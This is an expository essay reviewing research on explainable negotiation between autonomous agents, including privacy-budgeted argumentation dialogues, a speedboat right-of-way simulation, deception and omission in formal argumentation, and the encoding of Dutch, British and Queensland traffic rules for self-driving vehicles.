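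Even with a larger sample, the experiment could not separate the effect of the number of rules from other sources of difficulty. Raymond and colleagues define complexity as the number of rules, but the number of properties also rises, from two to six, and each level has only one ruleset. Players at the hard level may have struggled with the number of rules, the amount of data they had to look up for each agent, or the wording of a particular rule. How the rules are connected could also matter. Nine rules in a single ranking are easier to apply than nine rules with exceptions to one another, because a reader can start at the top and stop at the first rule that fits.

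A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that size alone matters. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how an AI system would classify wines or mushrooms. Some saw rules as a decision tree, a chart in which each answer leads to the next question. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between trees with two levels of questions and trees with three. A third level can double the number of possible endings, but a person following a single path answers only one more question. In Busy Barracks, by contrast, a player with nine rules may have to check most of them before finding the one that decides the case.

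### Better play without better understanding

A hint in Busy Barracks names the winning reason, and a player who knows whose reason won also knows who will give way. Someone could therefore play the hard version well without looking at the rule sheet, and nine of the 12 players of that version described something close to this.

To test whether the reasons contributed anything, the experiment would have needed a third kind of round in which the game announced only who had priority. If players did equally well in that round, the gain would have come from being told what to do. The alternating order allows a second check, because half of the hard players, or about six, had hints first and then played without them. If players learn the rules from hints, this group should have done better in the round without hints than those who began without them. Raymond and colleagues tested for effects of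 order only on the questionnaire answers, and found none.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues separated reading an explanation from remembering it. Their participants made 40 predictions, sometimes with the explanation on screen and sometimes without it, and learned after each one what the AI had decided. In the group given rules, accuracy for mushrooms was 78.7% with the rules visible and 63.9% with them hidden. For wine, it was 74.8% and 63.9%. Guessing would give 50%. A group given numerical weights for each property did about equally well whether the weights were visible or hidden.

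Some participants in a preliminary study explained their mistakes by saying they remembered that a rule compared some property with a threshold, but had forgotten the number or confused it with one from another branch. Even these results may overstate how much rules help people, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test at the start. A driver who gets good explanations on the road every day may likewise not know what to do when the explanations stop.

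Contrastive explanations may teach more than this. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 628 people choose exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, while a contrastive one notes that many people would choose resistance training and explains that pilates does more for flexibility. Participants answered five questions on their own, then 14 with one of these kinds of explanation or no help, and then five more on their own.

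After adjustment for starting performance, people who had seen contrastive explanations got 47% of the final questions right, compared with 39% for those who had seen one-sided explanations and 32% for those who had no help. During the assisted part, accuracy was nearly the same with the two kinds of explanation, at 56% and 58%. Measuring only assisted performance, as Busy Barracks did for its rounds with hints, would have missed the difference in learning. Participants' own sense of competence did not correlate with how much they had learned, so it would not have revealed the difference either.

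X-CORE's hints are also contrastive, but the method for choosing the contrast is different. Buçinca and colleagues trained a model on earlier answers to predict the mistake people were likely to make. When they used a randomly chosen alternative instead, the final score was 41% rather than 47%, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). In Busy Barracks, the losing reason comes from a dialogue in which software argues for both sides and picks its arguments at random. With two rules there are few arguments to pick from, but with nine the hint may well rebut a reason the player never considered.

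### When the advice is wrong

Following the hint was always the best policy in Busy Barracks, because the agents made no mistakes and hint and action came from the same dialogue. On a real road, one vehicle may have outdated information about another, so some explanations may be mistaken, and a person who follows every explanation will follow those too.

Buçinca and colleagues deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in about 29% of cases. People followed the wrong advice 58% of the time, whether the explanation was contrastive or one-sided. On those questions, participants with AI help chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone. Contrastive explanations may not have prevented this because, whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative it mentioned was even worse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) similarly found that adding explanations raised the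 rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make them overrule wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without).

Showing people the structure of an argument can help them catch errors, at least in some tasks. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people 15 puzzles each, along with a language model's reasoning, which led to a wrong answer in five of them. Some people read the reasoning as text, and others saw the same content as a map of claims with links for support and objection. In difficult verbal puzzles, the maps reduced how often people followed wrong reasoning by about 20 percentage points and increased how often they corrected it by about 18. In easy ones, the maps made no reliable difference, which resembles the pattern in Busy Barracks. However, *Graphionale* compared two formats of explanation, not an explanation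 with none.

The people who benefited from the maps rated them as less satisfying and harder to use than text. In visual-pattern puzzles, maps made people 23 points worse at correcting errors, yet people found them more engaging and helpful. Wang and colleagues suggest that the maps gave people a feeling of understanding that replaced checking. The hard players' praise for the hints in Busy Barracks is therefore weak evidence that they had followed the reasoning.

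## Speedboats with secrets to keep: disputes under limited disclosure

In Busy Barracks, players could see every agent's rank and task, so citing them revealed nothing new. In many disputes, though, the winning reason is something a person would rather not tell a stranger. Raymond and colleagues extended X-CORE to such disputes in *Agree to Disagree*, published as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2022. Their agents know everything about themselves and little about each other, and they may concede a dispute to keep a fact private.

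### Making a claim costs a fact

Belle and Cadence both want the same priority seat on a bus. Their culture contains the motion γ ("I think I should have this seat") and two arguments that attack it, a ("I am older than you") and b ("I have a more serious health condition"). Argument b also attacks a, so the graph is the same as in the rank-and-task culture, with new labels. But neither passenger can run the verifiers, because each knows only her own age and health.

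Raymond and colleagues therefore split every argument except the motion into four, with a *hypothesis* and a *verified fact* for each side. A side may put forward a hypothesis without proof, but may use a verified fact only if the fact's verifier returns True. They split the motion into two hypotheses, one for each side, so the seat culture's three arguments become ten.

A passenger who puts forward a hypothesis must disclose her own value for the property in question. Otherwise, the two passengers could exchange empty hypotheses forever. The listener already knows her own value, so once she has the speaker's, she can run the verifier.

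Suppose Cadence asks for the seat, and Belle replies that she is 60 and may be older than Cadence. Cadence now knows which of them is older. If Cadence is, she can give her age and refute Belle's claim. Or she can keep her age private and reply that she may have the more serious health condition, which means telling Belle what it is. Both replies are allowed because a verified fact defeats the other side's hypothesis about the same property, and a hypothesis keeps the attacks that the original argument had in the culture. So "I may be more ill" defeats both "I may be older" and "I am older".

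These definitions have two consequences that the paper does not discuss. First, even a hopeless claim can force the other passenger to reveal private facts. Belle can claim that she may be older even if she is 20, and Cadence must disclose her age or health to answer. Second, ties favour whoever makes the claim. If both passengers are 60, Cadence cannot verify that she is older, so she must bring up her health or give way. Ties in age are rare, but they would be common in a culture with many yes-or-no properties.

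Every argument has a privacy cost τ, a whole number, and every agent w has a privacy budget β(w). An agent may make a move only if the total cost of its moves, including the new one, stays within the budget:

Σ τ(arg(m)) ≤ β(w), summed over all moves m by w.

A dispute can now end in two ways. The loser may run out of arguments and accept the result, or may still have an argument but give way unconvinced because using it would reveal more than the disclosure limit allows. The second ending gives the paper its title.

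Disclosure costs are the same for everyone, so a passenger who mentions a broken leg incurs the same cost as one who mentions an illness she has hidden from her employer. Raymond and colleagues leave costs that vary between agents to future work.

### Who should have won, and who thinks so

Once agents can withhold facts, the wrong side may win, and the loser may think so whether or not it is true. Raymond and colleagues measure the two problems separately. Let d(a) be the full description of agent a, and let α(a) be the part that a discloses within its budget. Three functions each name a winner:

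- ω(d(a), d(b)) is the winner under the shared culture if all the facts are known.
- φ(α(a), α(b)) is the actual winner, given what the two agents disclosed.
- ω\*(d(a), α(b)) is the agent that a thinks should win, given everything a knows about itself and what b disclosed. The function for b is the mirror image.

The *objective loss* of a dispute is 0 if φ and ω give the same winner and 1 otherwise. The *subjective loss* for an agent is 0 if φ matches that agent's ω\* and 1 otherwise.

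The two losses can occur in any combination. In the seat examples below, Belle is 60, and Cadence is 50 and has arthritis. The penalty is 2 for disclosing one's age and 5 for disclosing one's health. Cadence always speaks first.

| Winner | Loser | Objective loss | Subjective loss (loser) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Convinced | 0 | 0 | Both have a budget of 7. Belle gives her age, Cadence mentions her arthritis, and Belle discloses a serious heart condition. |
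| Right | Unconvinced | 0 | 1 | Both have a budget of 2. Belle gives her age, and Cadence cannot afford to mention her arthritis. Belle's heart condition, which never comes up, would have won her the seat anyway. |
| Wrong | Unconvinced | 1 | 1 | The same happens, but Belle is healthy. Cadence should have had the seat. |
| Wrong | Convinced | 1 | 0 | A bus claims a single-lane bridge because buses go first, and hides that it is out of service. The car's driver agrees that the bus should go first. |

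The bridge example shows why nobody can measure fairness by asking the losers of a dispute. The driver has no complaint because the bus withheld the fact that would justify one.

Raymond and colleagues prove that both losses are zero for every pair of agents under three conditions. The procedure for settling disputes must pick the fair winner given all the facts ("publicly sound"). Each agent must agree with the fair outcome given all the facts ("reasonable"). The budgets must be large enough for everyone to disclose everything. The proof replaces α(a) with d(a) and α(b) with d(b), so the first condition gives φ = ω and the second gives ω\* = ω. The result extends to the whole population under a further condition, that a system is fair as a whole if all its disputes end fairly.

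The theorem does little more than restate its conditions, and the paper describes the losses as falling to zero "definitionally". The theorem does not show that a real procedure meets the first condition, and the dialogue game does not always do so. For example, the bus halfway across the bridge could lose to the car even though neither had hidden anything.

### Four ways to choose an argument

How often disputes go wrong also depends on which arguments the agents choose to make. Finding the best choice is hard. *Agree to Disagree* notes that optimal play can be intractable in games with hidden information, and *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) shows that a closely related problem, choosing which private arguments to put forward, belongs to a class for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. Raymond and colleagues therefore compared four simple strategies:

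- *random*: choose any available argument;
- *cheapest-first*: choose the argument with the lowest privacy cost;
- *offensive*: choose the argument that attacks the most others;
- *defensive*: choose the argument with the fewest attackers.

The experiment used 1,900 randomly generated cultures without cycles, each with a population of 50 agents that had random properties. Arguments cost between 1 and 20 units, and budgets ranged from 0 to 59. All agents in a population used the same strategy and had the same budget.

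All four strategies did badly when agents had almost no budget, because the agents could hardly say anything. At larger budgets, the defensive strategy had the lowest subjective and objective losses. In a second experiment with unlimited budgets and about 10 million dialogues, it also settled disputes at the lowest privacy cost. An argument with few attackers is likely to end the exchange, after which neither side has to disclose anything more.

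Subjective loss necessarily fell to zero under every strategy as budgets grew, because the experiment counted a dispute as subjectively unfair only when an agent ran out of budget. Objective loss levelled off above zero, mainly because of the full test used as the standard. Under that test, if two agents each have a reason the other cannot answer, both motions fail and neither agent ranks above the other.

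The scoring formula, which compares the order of precedence from the dialogues with the standard's order, adds to the problem. A pair of agents adds 1 to the loss if the two orders rank it in opposite ways, 2/3 if only one ranks it, and 1/3 if neither does. So even a perfect copy of the standard's order would have a loss above zero if the standard left any pair unranked. The four strategies can still be compared, since all were scored against the same standard with the same formula.

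### Sixteen boats in a channel

Random cultures show what happens on average, but they are unlike any a person would write, so Raymond and colleagues also wrote a culture for speedboats. It has a motion and 13 properties, and they simulated the boats' movement as well as their arguments. The rules are fictional and differ from the legal rules for vessels. Disclosing whether a boat is civilian or military has no cost, but disclosing sensitive properties does, such as 20 for an undercover operation and 16 for a prime minister on board.

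In each run, 16 boats started on a stretch of water 20 km long and 2 km wide. Eight started from each end, close to the middle line, and headed straight for the opposite end at up to 30 m/s. When two boats came within 1,000 m of each other, they began a dialogue about right of way. The loser then steered around the winner. If they came within 100 m, the winner had to turn as well.

Privacy costs in this simulation stand for time, on the assumption that a crew needs longer to get clearance for more sensitive information. The more the two boats disclose, the later the loser starts to turn. If z is their combined cost and 2g is their combined budget, the loser starts at a distance of

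r = r_max − (z/2g)(r_max − r_crit),

where r_max = 1,000 m and r_crit = 100 m. In the main experiment 2g was 60, so every unit of cost used up 15 m. Two boats heading straight for each other at full speed close at 60 m/s, which makes that a quarter of a second.

| Combined cost z | Loser starts to turn at | Time until the boats would meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 m | 16.7 s |
| 20 | 700 m | 11.7 s |
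| 60 | 100 m | 1.7 s |

At a cost of 60, the loser starts to turn at the distance where the winner has to turn too, so winning the argument hardly helps. The paper lists this case under objective unfairness, but the harm comes from the delay. By the paper's own definition, the objective loss is 0 because the right boat won.

Always disclosing the lowest-cost fact available was the worst strategy, although one might expect it to save boats time. The following exchange, worked out from the paper's costs and attacks, shows why. Boats A and B each have a budget of 30, always use their lowest-cost reply, and make only true claims.

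| Boat | Claim | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | I have right of way | 0 |
| B | My boat is of a higher category | 0 |
| A | I am on a task and you are not | 3 |
| B | My kind of task is more important | 7 |
| A | I have a higher military rank on board | 8 |
| B | I have stronger diplomatic credentials | 12 |
| A | I have a more sensitive payload | 15 |

B's only possible reply now concerns undercover operations and costs 20. B has already spent 19, so it gives way unconvinced. The combined cost is 45, which leaves the boats 325 m, or 5.4 seconds. If B had cited its diplomatic credentials straight away, A would have answered with its payload and still won, but at a combined cost of 27, which would have left 595 m, or 9.9 seconds.

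In the random cultures, an argument's strength was unrelated to how private it was. In the boat culture, stronger arguments tend to be more private, as in the bus example, where health is both the stronger reason and the more private one. An agent that starts with the least private arguments therefore starts with weak ones, which the other side can easily answer, and ends up giving up privacy on both the weak arguments and the strong ones. In 48,000 dialogues per strategy without budget limits, this strategy gave up the most privacy. The offensive and defensive strategies performed about equally well, because the arguments that attack many others in this culture also tend to have few attackers.

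Raymond and colleagues then ran 100 full simulations with each strategy. They compared each boat's actual path with the path it would have taken if every dispute had ended correctly and immediately, and with the path it would have taken if it had refused to give way whenever it lost a dispute without being convinced. The offensive and defensive strategies kept the actual paths closest to both, gave smoother rides and almost eliminated subjective unfairness. Random choice came third and cheapest-first last.

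That order contradicts the remark in the paper's discussion that any informed strategy outperforms random choice. Cheapest-first is informed, since it uses the costs, but it did worse than random choice here. The reported significance levels also deserve some caution, because the tests on ride comfort treat the 1,600 boats per strategy as independent observations, even though the 16 boats in each run swerved around one another. Because all boats in a run used the same strategy, the simulation does not show how a defensive boat would fare against boats using other strategies.

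### Other ways to limit disclosure

The idea behind cheapest-first appeared earlier in *Loose Lips Sink Ships?*, where Oren, Norman and Preece proposed that an agent should reveal as little as possible to the other participants in a dialogue. Their *Arguing with Confidential Information* assigns a cost to revealing information and a value to winning, drawing or losing, and the agent tries to get the best total. Belle could then keep her heart condition private in a dispute over a seat but reveal it in one over a hospital bed. A fixed budget does not adapt to the stakes in this way.

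*PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) uses levels instead of a budget. Its agents argue about who may see content that concerns several people, such as a group photo. Each agent sorts what it knows into levels, from least to most sensitive. When it runs out of arguments at one level, it moves to the next with a set probability and otherwise forfeits. An agent with four levels and a probability of 75% is willing to go to the last level in about 42% of cases (0.75³).

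*PACCART* matched 80 types of agent against one another in 200 generated disputes. Agents with more levels, or with a lower probability of moving on, concealed more and won less. But agents that contributed a little at each turn, instead of everything useful they had, concealed more and won more. This seems to conflict with the boat simulation, where disclosing the least at each move was a mistake. The difference is probably that in *PACCART* a longer argument gives an opponent more points to attack, so a short argument is also safer. In the boat simulation, the arguments that disclosed the least were easy to defeat.

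Concealment alone may not make people trust such an agent. Di Scala and Yolum described their agent to 105 people, who rated their trust in it without using it. The basic version scored 2.86 out of 5, and a version that conceals information scored 2.94. Only the full version, which also adapts to its user's attitude to privacy, works in teams and explains itself, reached 3.47.

Agents can also rely on their own judgement about what to share, with no enforced limit. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of language models, each holding a fictional person's private details, in tasks such as talking to a landlord or a psychiatrist. Leakage of inappropriate details rose up to threefold when conversations went from one turn to six. Across seven open-weight models, those that shared more of the details required for the task also leaked more unnecessary ones.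 The models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the effect of length fits the results for the defensive strategy, since a dispute that ends early leaves less opportunity for disclosure.

### Lies and omissions

Raymond and colleagues assume that the boats never lie, and the whole design depends on this. When Belle says she is 60, Cadence's verifier compares 60 with Cadence's own age, but nothing checks whether Belle is 60. A boat could win nearly every dispute by falsely claiming to have a prime minister aboard.

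In *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé worked out when agents have no reason to lie. In their model, each agent submits a set of arguments and wants one particular argument to end up in the grounded extension. They prove that honesty is always an agent's best strategy if none of its own arguments works against the argument it wants accepted, directly or through a chain of attacks, and no argument it would have to make up helps defend that argument.

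Disputes over priority almost inevitably break the second condition. Belle could defend her claim to the seat against Cadence's greater age by falsely claiming to be more ill, and any high-ranking reason could be faked to the same effect in any culture of this kind. Because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, breaking one does not prove that a lie would work, but here it plainly does. Changing which arguments attack which would not help unless the culture stopped giving priority to those who need it, so someone has to check the facts.

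Some properties are easier to verify than others. An authority could issue signed certificates for a boat's category or a crew member's rank, and a dispatcher could confirm that a boat is on a task, but nobody could certify a fire on board in advance. A certificate for an undercover operation would itself be secret, and the other boat would need to know which authority to trust. Cryptographic protocols can establish which of two numbers is larger without revealing either, so Belle and Cadence could in principle find out who is older without stating their ages. That would protect privacy, but a passenger could still enter a false age.

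Penalties are an alternative to checking everything in advance. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) uses as its main example a politician who hears two economists on opposite sides and checks each historical case they submit. An economist who submits a case that does not support their side loses at once. Rahwan and colleagues similarly assume, in part of their analysis, that an outside verifier expels any agent it catches inventing arguments. The politician has time to look up eight cases, but two boats ten seconds apart do not have time for such checks, so a penalty would have to follow later, from an inspection of the recorded dialogue.

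Checking what agents say does not stop them from leaving things out. In an example by Rahwan and colleagues, argument A attacks B, B attacks C, and C attacks D. One agent holds A and D, both true, and wants D accepted. If it discloses both, A defeats B, which leaves C free to defeat D. If it withholds A, then B defeats C, so D survives. No verifier can object, because everything the agent said was true.

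Takahashi and Yokohama, in *On a Formal Treatment of Deception in Argumentative Dialogues*, give the listener a way to challenge such omissions. Alice urges Bob to apply to Professor Charlie's laboratory because Charlie is generous. She knows that Charlie is also strict and that Bob dislikes strict professors. Bob keeps a model of what Alice knows, and if her argument does not hold up in that model, he can make a "suspect" move, accusing her of hiding that Charlie is strict. Alice must immediately answer with an "excuse", an argument that defeats the one she appears to be hiding. She may say, for example, that Charlie is strict but helps his students get promoted.

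They prove that a speaker who makes an honest argument can always give an honest excuse, provided the listener's model of her includes only arguments she really has. But a dishonest speaker with enough counterarguments can answer every suspicion and escape detection.

Privacy budgets undermine the guarantee for honest speakers. An excuse is another argument, so giving one in a privacy-aware dialogue uses up some of the agent's privacy budget. An honest agent with no budget left cannot give its excuse. Under the protocol of Takahashi and Yokohama, an agent that gives no excuse counts as dishonest whether or not it deceived anyone, so a boat that stays silent to protect a passenger would look the same as one that stays silent to hide a deception.

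## Road traffic law: what real statutes demand of an encoding

Raymond and colleagues wrote their own rules for the barracks and the speedboats, so they could give every property a value and rank the rules as they liked. Legislators write traffic law for human drivers and rely on them to work out what it leaves unstated. In 2017, Prakken examined Dutch traffic law to see how well a self-driving vehicle could follow it. He concluded that existing logics can represent the structure of the rules, including exceptions and priorities, but cannot supply the judgement that some of the terms require.

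### What the Dutch rules contain

Most Dutch road rules come from the Road Traffic Act 1994 and the lower-ranking Traffic Rules and Signs Regulations 1990. The regulations contain many exceptions. Under Article 3, drivers must keep right as much as possible, but cyclists may ride in pairs. Under Article 13, drivers in a motorway traffic jam need not use the rightmost lane.

Rules also conflict. Article 14 forbids drivers to block a junction, while Article 82 obliges them to obey a police officer, who may order them to stop on one. Article 84 gives the officer's order priority. Other articles rank signs above general rules, and traffic lights above signs about giving way. Where no article settles a conflict, lawyers apply general principles, such as that a specific rule overrides a general one and a statute overrides a regulation. Even these principles did not settle whether a driver who is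 reversing or changing lanes must give way to someone who would otherwise have to give way to them, and in 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court decided that the driver must. Someone encoding only the legislation would not know which of the two arguments should attack the other.

Article 5 of the Act forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic. It is open-textured, because nobody can list in advance everything that counts as danger. It serves as a fallback for dangerous conduct that no specific rule forbids, and as an unwritten exception to any specific rule that would be dangerous to follow. In a culture, it would attack almost every other argument, and no programmer could write a complete verifier for it. Other terms are vague, with no sharp boundary. For example, a yellow light means stop unless the vehicle is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible.

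Driving very cautiously does not avoid the problem. Google once limited its test cars to 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and Californian police stopped one that was holding up traffic at 24 mph. Prakken thinks the same behaviour would breach Article 5.

Changes to the law cause less difficulty than in tax or social security law, because traffic law is fairly short and stable. But the rules for a particular road can change overnight. Article 63a gives temporary signs priority over permanent ones, and a vehicle that relies on a stored map may miss the temporary signs.

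Some provisions are precise enough for people but assume common sense. Article 49 requires drivers to give way to people who move with difficulty, and Article 16 forbids drivers to cut through a motorised funeral procession. An autonomous vehicle has to recognise such people and processions from sensor data. It may also need local knowledge, such as the fact, noted by one Dutch court, that cyclists in a large city like Amsterdam often ride in the dark without lights.

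McLachlan, Neil and colleagues (2021), in *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, trace part of the difficulty to the different rules for manufacturers and drivers. Manufacturers must follow exact technical rules when they build brakes, while drivers must follow vague rules about using them with due care and attention. Automation makes the manufacturer responsible for both kinds of rule. Some rules for drivers also have no obvious application to an automated car. Under the British Highway Code, drivers should use their mirrors, which a car with rear-facing sensors may not need. Drivers are also legally responsible for children's seat belts, a duty that somebody else would have to take over.

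### Building a vehicle that complies

Prakken considers three ways to design a law-abiding vehicle. One is *regimentation*, which means building the vehicle so that it cannot break the rules and verifying this before it drives. He thinks this has limited value in open traffic because designers cannot foresee every situation.

In the *reasoning* approach, the vehicle stores the rules and infers what they require. Prakken regards the representation of exceptions and priorities as essentially solved. But a logic provides no way to detect when an unwritten exception is needed or to determine what counts as danger. Programs that construct arguments from earlier court cases might help with such questions in other fields of law, but Dutch judgments on traffic accidents are too few and too varied to guide a car while it is driving.

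*Training* lets the vehicle learn lawful behaviour from examples. This doesn't guarantee that the vehicle will obey the law, so developers have to test the result. Prakken leaves open whether driving is simple enough for training to work.

All three approaches need a formal version of the law, because whether a manoeuvre is legal depends on how several rules rank against one another. For regimentation and training, Prakken suggests that a program convert the ranked rules into rules with explicit exceptions. The duty to keep right would then read "keep right, unless you are in a motorway traffic jam or an officer directs otherwise". For open-textured terms, he recommends that government, industry and possibly insurers agree on standards. A vehicle doesn't need the full meaning of "danger" if it has a policy that keeps it within the law.

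Prakken also doubts that vehicles need argumentation. A court case has two sides, but a car designed to obey the law has no adversary, and a log file may be enough to explain its behaviour afterwards. This argument is convincing for speed limits and headlights, where a culture with motions and opponents would add nothing, but less so for right of way, where two parties need the same piece of road and have different information.

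Overtaking falls between the two, because the law mainly instructs the overtaking driver but also binds the driver being overtaken. Under section 145 of the Queensland Government's *Transport Operations (Road Use Management—Road Rules) Regulation 2009* (2009), a driver being overtaken across the centre of a two-way road must not speed up until the overtaking driver has returned to the lane and is a "sufficient distance" ahead.

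### Three encodings of overtaking

Rizaldi and Althoff's *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015) aims to establish whether a vehicle in a collision obeyed the law. It encodes motorway rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic in the theorem prover Isabelle and checks a black-box recording against each rule. The recording contains positions, orientations, speeds and accelerations, the lanes the vehicle occupied, and the state of its brake lights. One rule requires vehicles to use the rightmost free lane except when overtaking. Overtaking begins when the car touches the lane divider with another vehicle ahead of it, and ends when the car is completely back in its old lane with that vehicle behind it.

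This definition works badly in the cases it is meant for. A car that crashes halfway through the manoeuvre never returns to its lane, so by the definition it was not overtaking and had no excuse for crossing the divider.

The printed formula for the lane rule also contains an error. It applies the duty to keep right to any vehicle that is "not a priority vehicle *or* not overtaking". An ordinary car is not a priority vehicle, so it would have to keep right even while overtaking. The accompanying explanation requires "and" instead of "or". A theorem prover cannot catch such a mistake by itself, because it has no access to the treaty's meaning. Rizaldi and Althoff proved that their procedure for checking the brake-light rule matches its formula, and left consultation with legal and transport experts to future work.

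Bhuiyan and colleagues applied defeasible deontic logic, which is made for handling exceptions, to Queensland's overtaking rules. The logic has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, and lets an encoder rank conflicting rules. One of the rules they encoded, section 143(2), covers long vehicles with a sign that reads "do not overtake turning vehicle". A driver must not pass such a vehicle on the right while it is turning right and signalling, unless it is safe to do so.

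Their system takes data from a driving simulator every 0.05 seconds and uses database queries to decide which of 38 basic statements are true. It then uses logic to derive what the car must, may or must not do. In one example, the system forbids the car to pass a long vehicle that is about to turn, because it has no fact showing that the car has a clear view of approaching traffic. If that fact is added, the system permits the manoeuvre.

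Bhuiyan and colleagues tested the system by showing videos of 40 simulated manoeuvres to 24 ordinary drivers and eight driving instructors. People agreed with the system on legality 84% of the time in clear cases, but only 59% of the time in borderline cases, which were designed to fall close to the system's thresholds. Guessing would produce 50% agreement. The researchers take this as a sign that the borderline cases are ambiguous. The test measures agreement with drivers' opinions, and a court might judge the manoeuvres differently.

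Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, kept the rules outside the car's decision-making. Their adviser, RoTRA, receives a context (standard or emergency), a set of beliefs and a set of intentions. A rule applies if the context matches and the car has all the beliefs and intentions the rule lists. RoTRA returns the actions from every applicable rule, labelled "must" if they are legally binding and "should" if the Highway Code only recommends them. For example, if a car has its fog lights on in clear weather, RoTRA returns that it must switch them off, but the car decides whether to do so.

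Collenette and colleagues analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code and wrote 313 rules in Prolog. The encoding is broad but does not handle exceptions. Additional beliefs can make more rules apply but can never stop one from applying, so within a given context RoTRA is monotonic, like classical logic. If an officer waves a car through a red light, the rule about the light still returns "must stop" alongside any instruction to obey the officer. Collenette and colleagues noticed that the Code ranks officers above signs but did not encode this ranking. They suggest that a "must" should generally prevail over a "should", which does not help when both instructions are a "must".

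RoTRA was tested with simple cars in three grid-world scenarios. In the overtaking scenario, a car that followed all the advice passed a slower vehicle and moved back to the left lane. A car that followed only the "must" rules passed safely but stayed in the overtaking lane, because the Code only recommends moving back.

| | Rizaldi and Althoff | Bhuiyan and colleagues | Collenette and colleagues |
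|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Recorded motion | Simulator data, turned into true statements | Context, beliefs and intentions |
| Exceptions | Conditions inside each formula | Ranked rules | Separate rules for emergencies; no ranking |
| Output | Whether the vehicle complied | What is obligatory, forbidden or permitted | Actions the car must or should take |
| Test | Proof for the brake-light check | 40 manoeuvres, 32 human judges | Three simulated scenarios |

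### The overtaking rule as a culture

None of the three systems lets the two vehicles argue. The following translation of the Queensland rule into a culture shows what that would involve. A truck with the warning sign is about to turn right, and a car behind wants to pass it on the right. Traffic in Queensland keeps left, so the car would have to pass on the oncoming side, where the truck might turn across its path.

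Section 143(2) is not the only rule that applies. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *When Does Overtaking Become a Traffic Offence in New South Wales?* explains that drivers in that state may not overtake without a clear view of approaching traffic, and Bhuiyan and colleagues encode the same condition for Queensland. The culture therefore has a motion and four other arguments:

| Argument | Speaker | Attacks | Verifier returns True if |
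|---|---|---|---|
| μ: "I may pass you on the right" | Car | – | always |
| *turning*: "I have the sign and am turning right" | Truck | μ | the truck has the sign, is turning right and is signalling |
| *safe*: "I will be past before you turn" | Car | *turning* | T + m ≤ τ |
| *view*: "You may not pass without a clear view" | Truck | μ | always |
| *clear*: "I can see far enough" | Car | *view* | D ≥ (v_car + v_onc)T |

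Here T is the time the car needs to pass, m is a safety margin, τ is the time until the truck starts to turn, and D is the length of free road the car can see. The speeds v_car and v_onc are those of the car and of a possible oncoming vehicle. The verifier of *view* always returns True because the law forbids overtaking unless the view is clear, so the car has to wait if its sensors cannot establish D.

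Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s and the truck at 10 m/s, and the car has to gain 50 m on the truck to finish overtaking. Then T is 5 seconds. The truck will start to turn in 6.5 seconds. With a margin of 1 second, the car can verify *safe*, since 5 + 1 ≤ 6.5. However, if oncoming traffic may be travelling at 25 m/s, the car needs to see (20 + 25) × 5 = 225 m of free road, but a bend limits its view to 180 m. It cannot verify *clear*, so the law forbids it to overtake.

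The dialogue may still let the car go, depending on which true objection the truck chooses, as with the bus on the bridge. If the truck answers the motion with *view*, the car has no reply and waits. If the truck answers with *turning*, the car replies with *safe*, which nothing attacks, and wins. Yet the law contains two separate prohibitions, and the car has to satisfy both.

An encoder could try to close the gap by adding attacks from *view* to *safe* and from *turning* to *clear*, so that the truck can always raise its second objection. This gives the right winner in the dialogue, but it creates a cycle: *turning* attacks *clear*, *clear* attacks *view*, *view* attacks *safe*, and *safe* attacks *turning*. When the car can verify both *safe* and *clear*, the grounded extension is then empty, although the car is entitled to pass. It seems better to keep the graph faithful to the law and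 use a game that lets players return to earlier moves.

### Putting a number on "safe"

The verdict in this example also depends on the margin m, for which the law gives no value. With m = 2 seconds instead of 1, the car can no longer verify *safe*, since 5 + 2 > 6.5, and the truck wins whichever objection it chooses. The encoder cannot determine the right margin from either the culture or the dialogue game.

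Legislators sometimes set a numeric limit. Section 151A of the Queensland Government regulation restricts motorcyclists who ride between lines of slow traffic. They break the law if they exceed 30 km/h, which a program can check directly. They also break it, whatever their speed, if "it is not safe" to ride there, which an encoder has to interpret.

The distance between vehicles has received the most attention. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, note that the Vienna Convention does not clearly define how large a safe distance is. The German rule, which *SanDRA* (2025) formalises for a system that uses a language model to make driving decisions, is more specific. The gap must generally be large enough for the driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. This still leaves the encoder to decide how hard each vehicle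 can brake and how quickly the second one reacts. If the follower travels at speed v_f, reacts after δ seconds and brakes at rate b_f, and the leader travels at v_l and brakes at b_l, then the follower stops in time if the initial gap exceeds

d = v_f δ + v_f²/(2b_f) − v_l²/(2b_l),

provided that the follower is at least as fast as the leader and brakes no harder. For two vehicles at 30 m/s (108 km/h), plausible assumptions give very different distances:

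| Follower brakes at | Leader brakes at | Reaction time | Gap must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | none | 0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | none | 11 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 1 s | 30 m |
| 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 1 s | 41 m |

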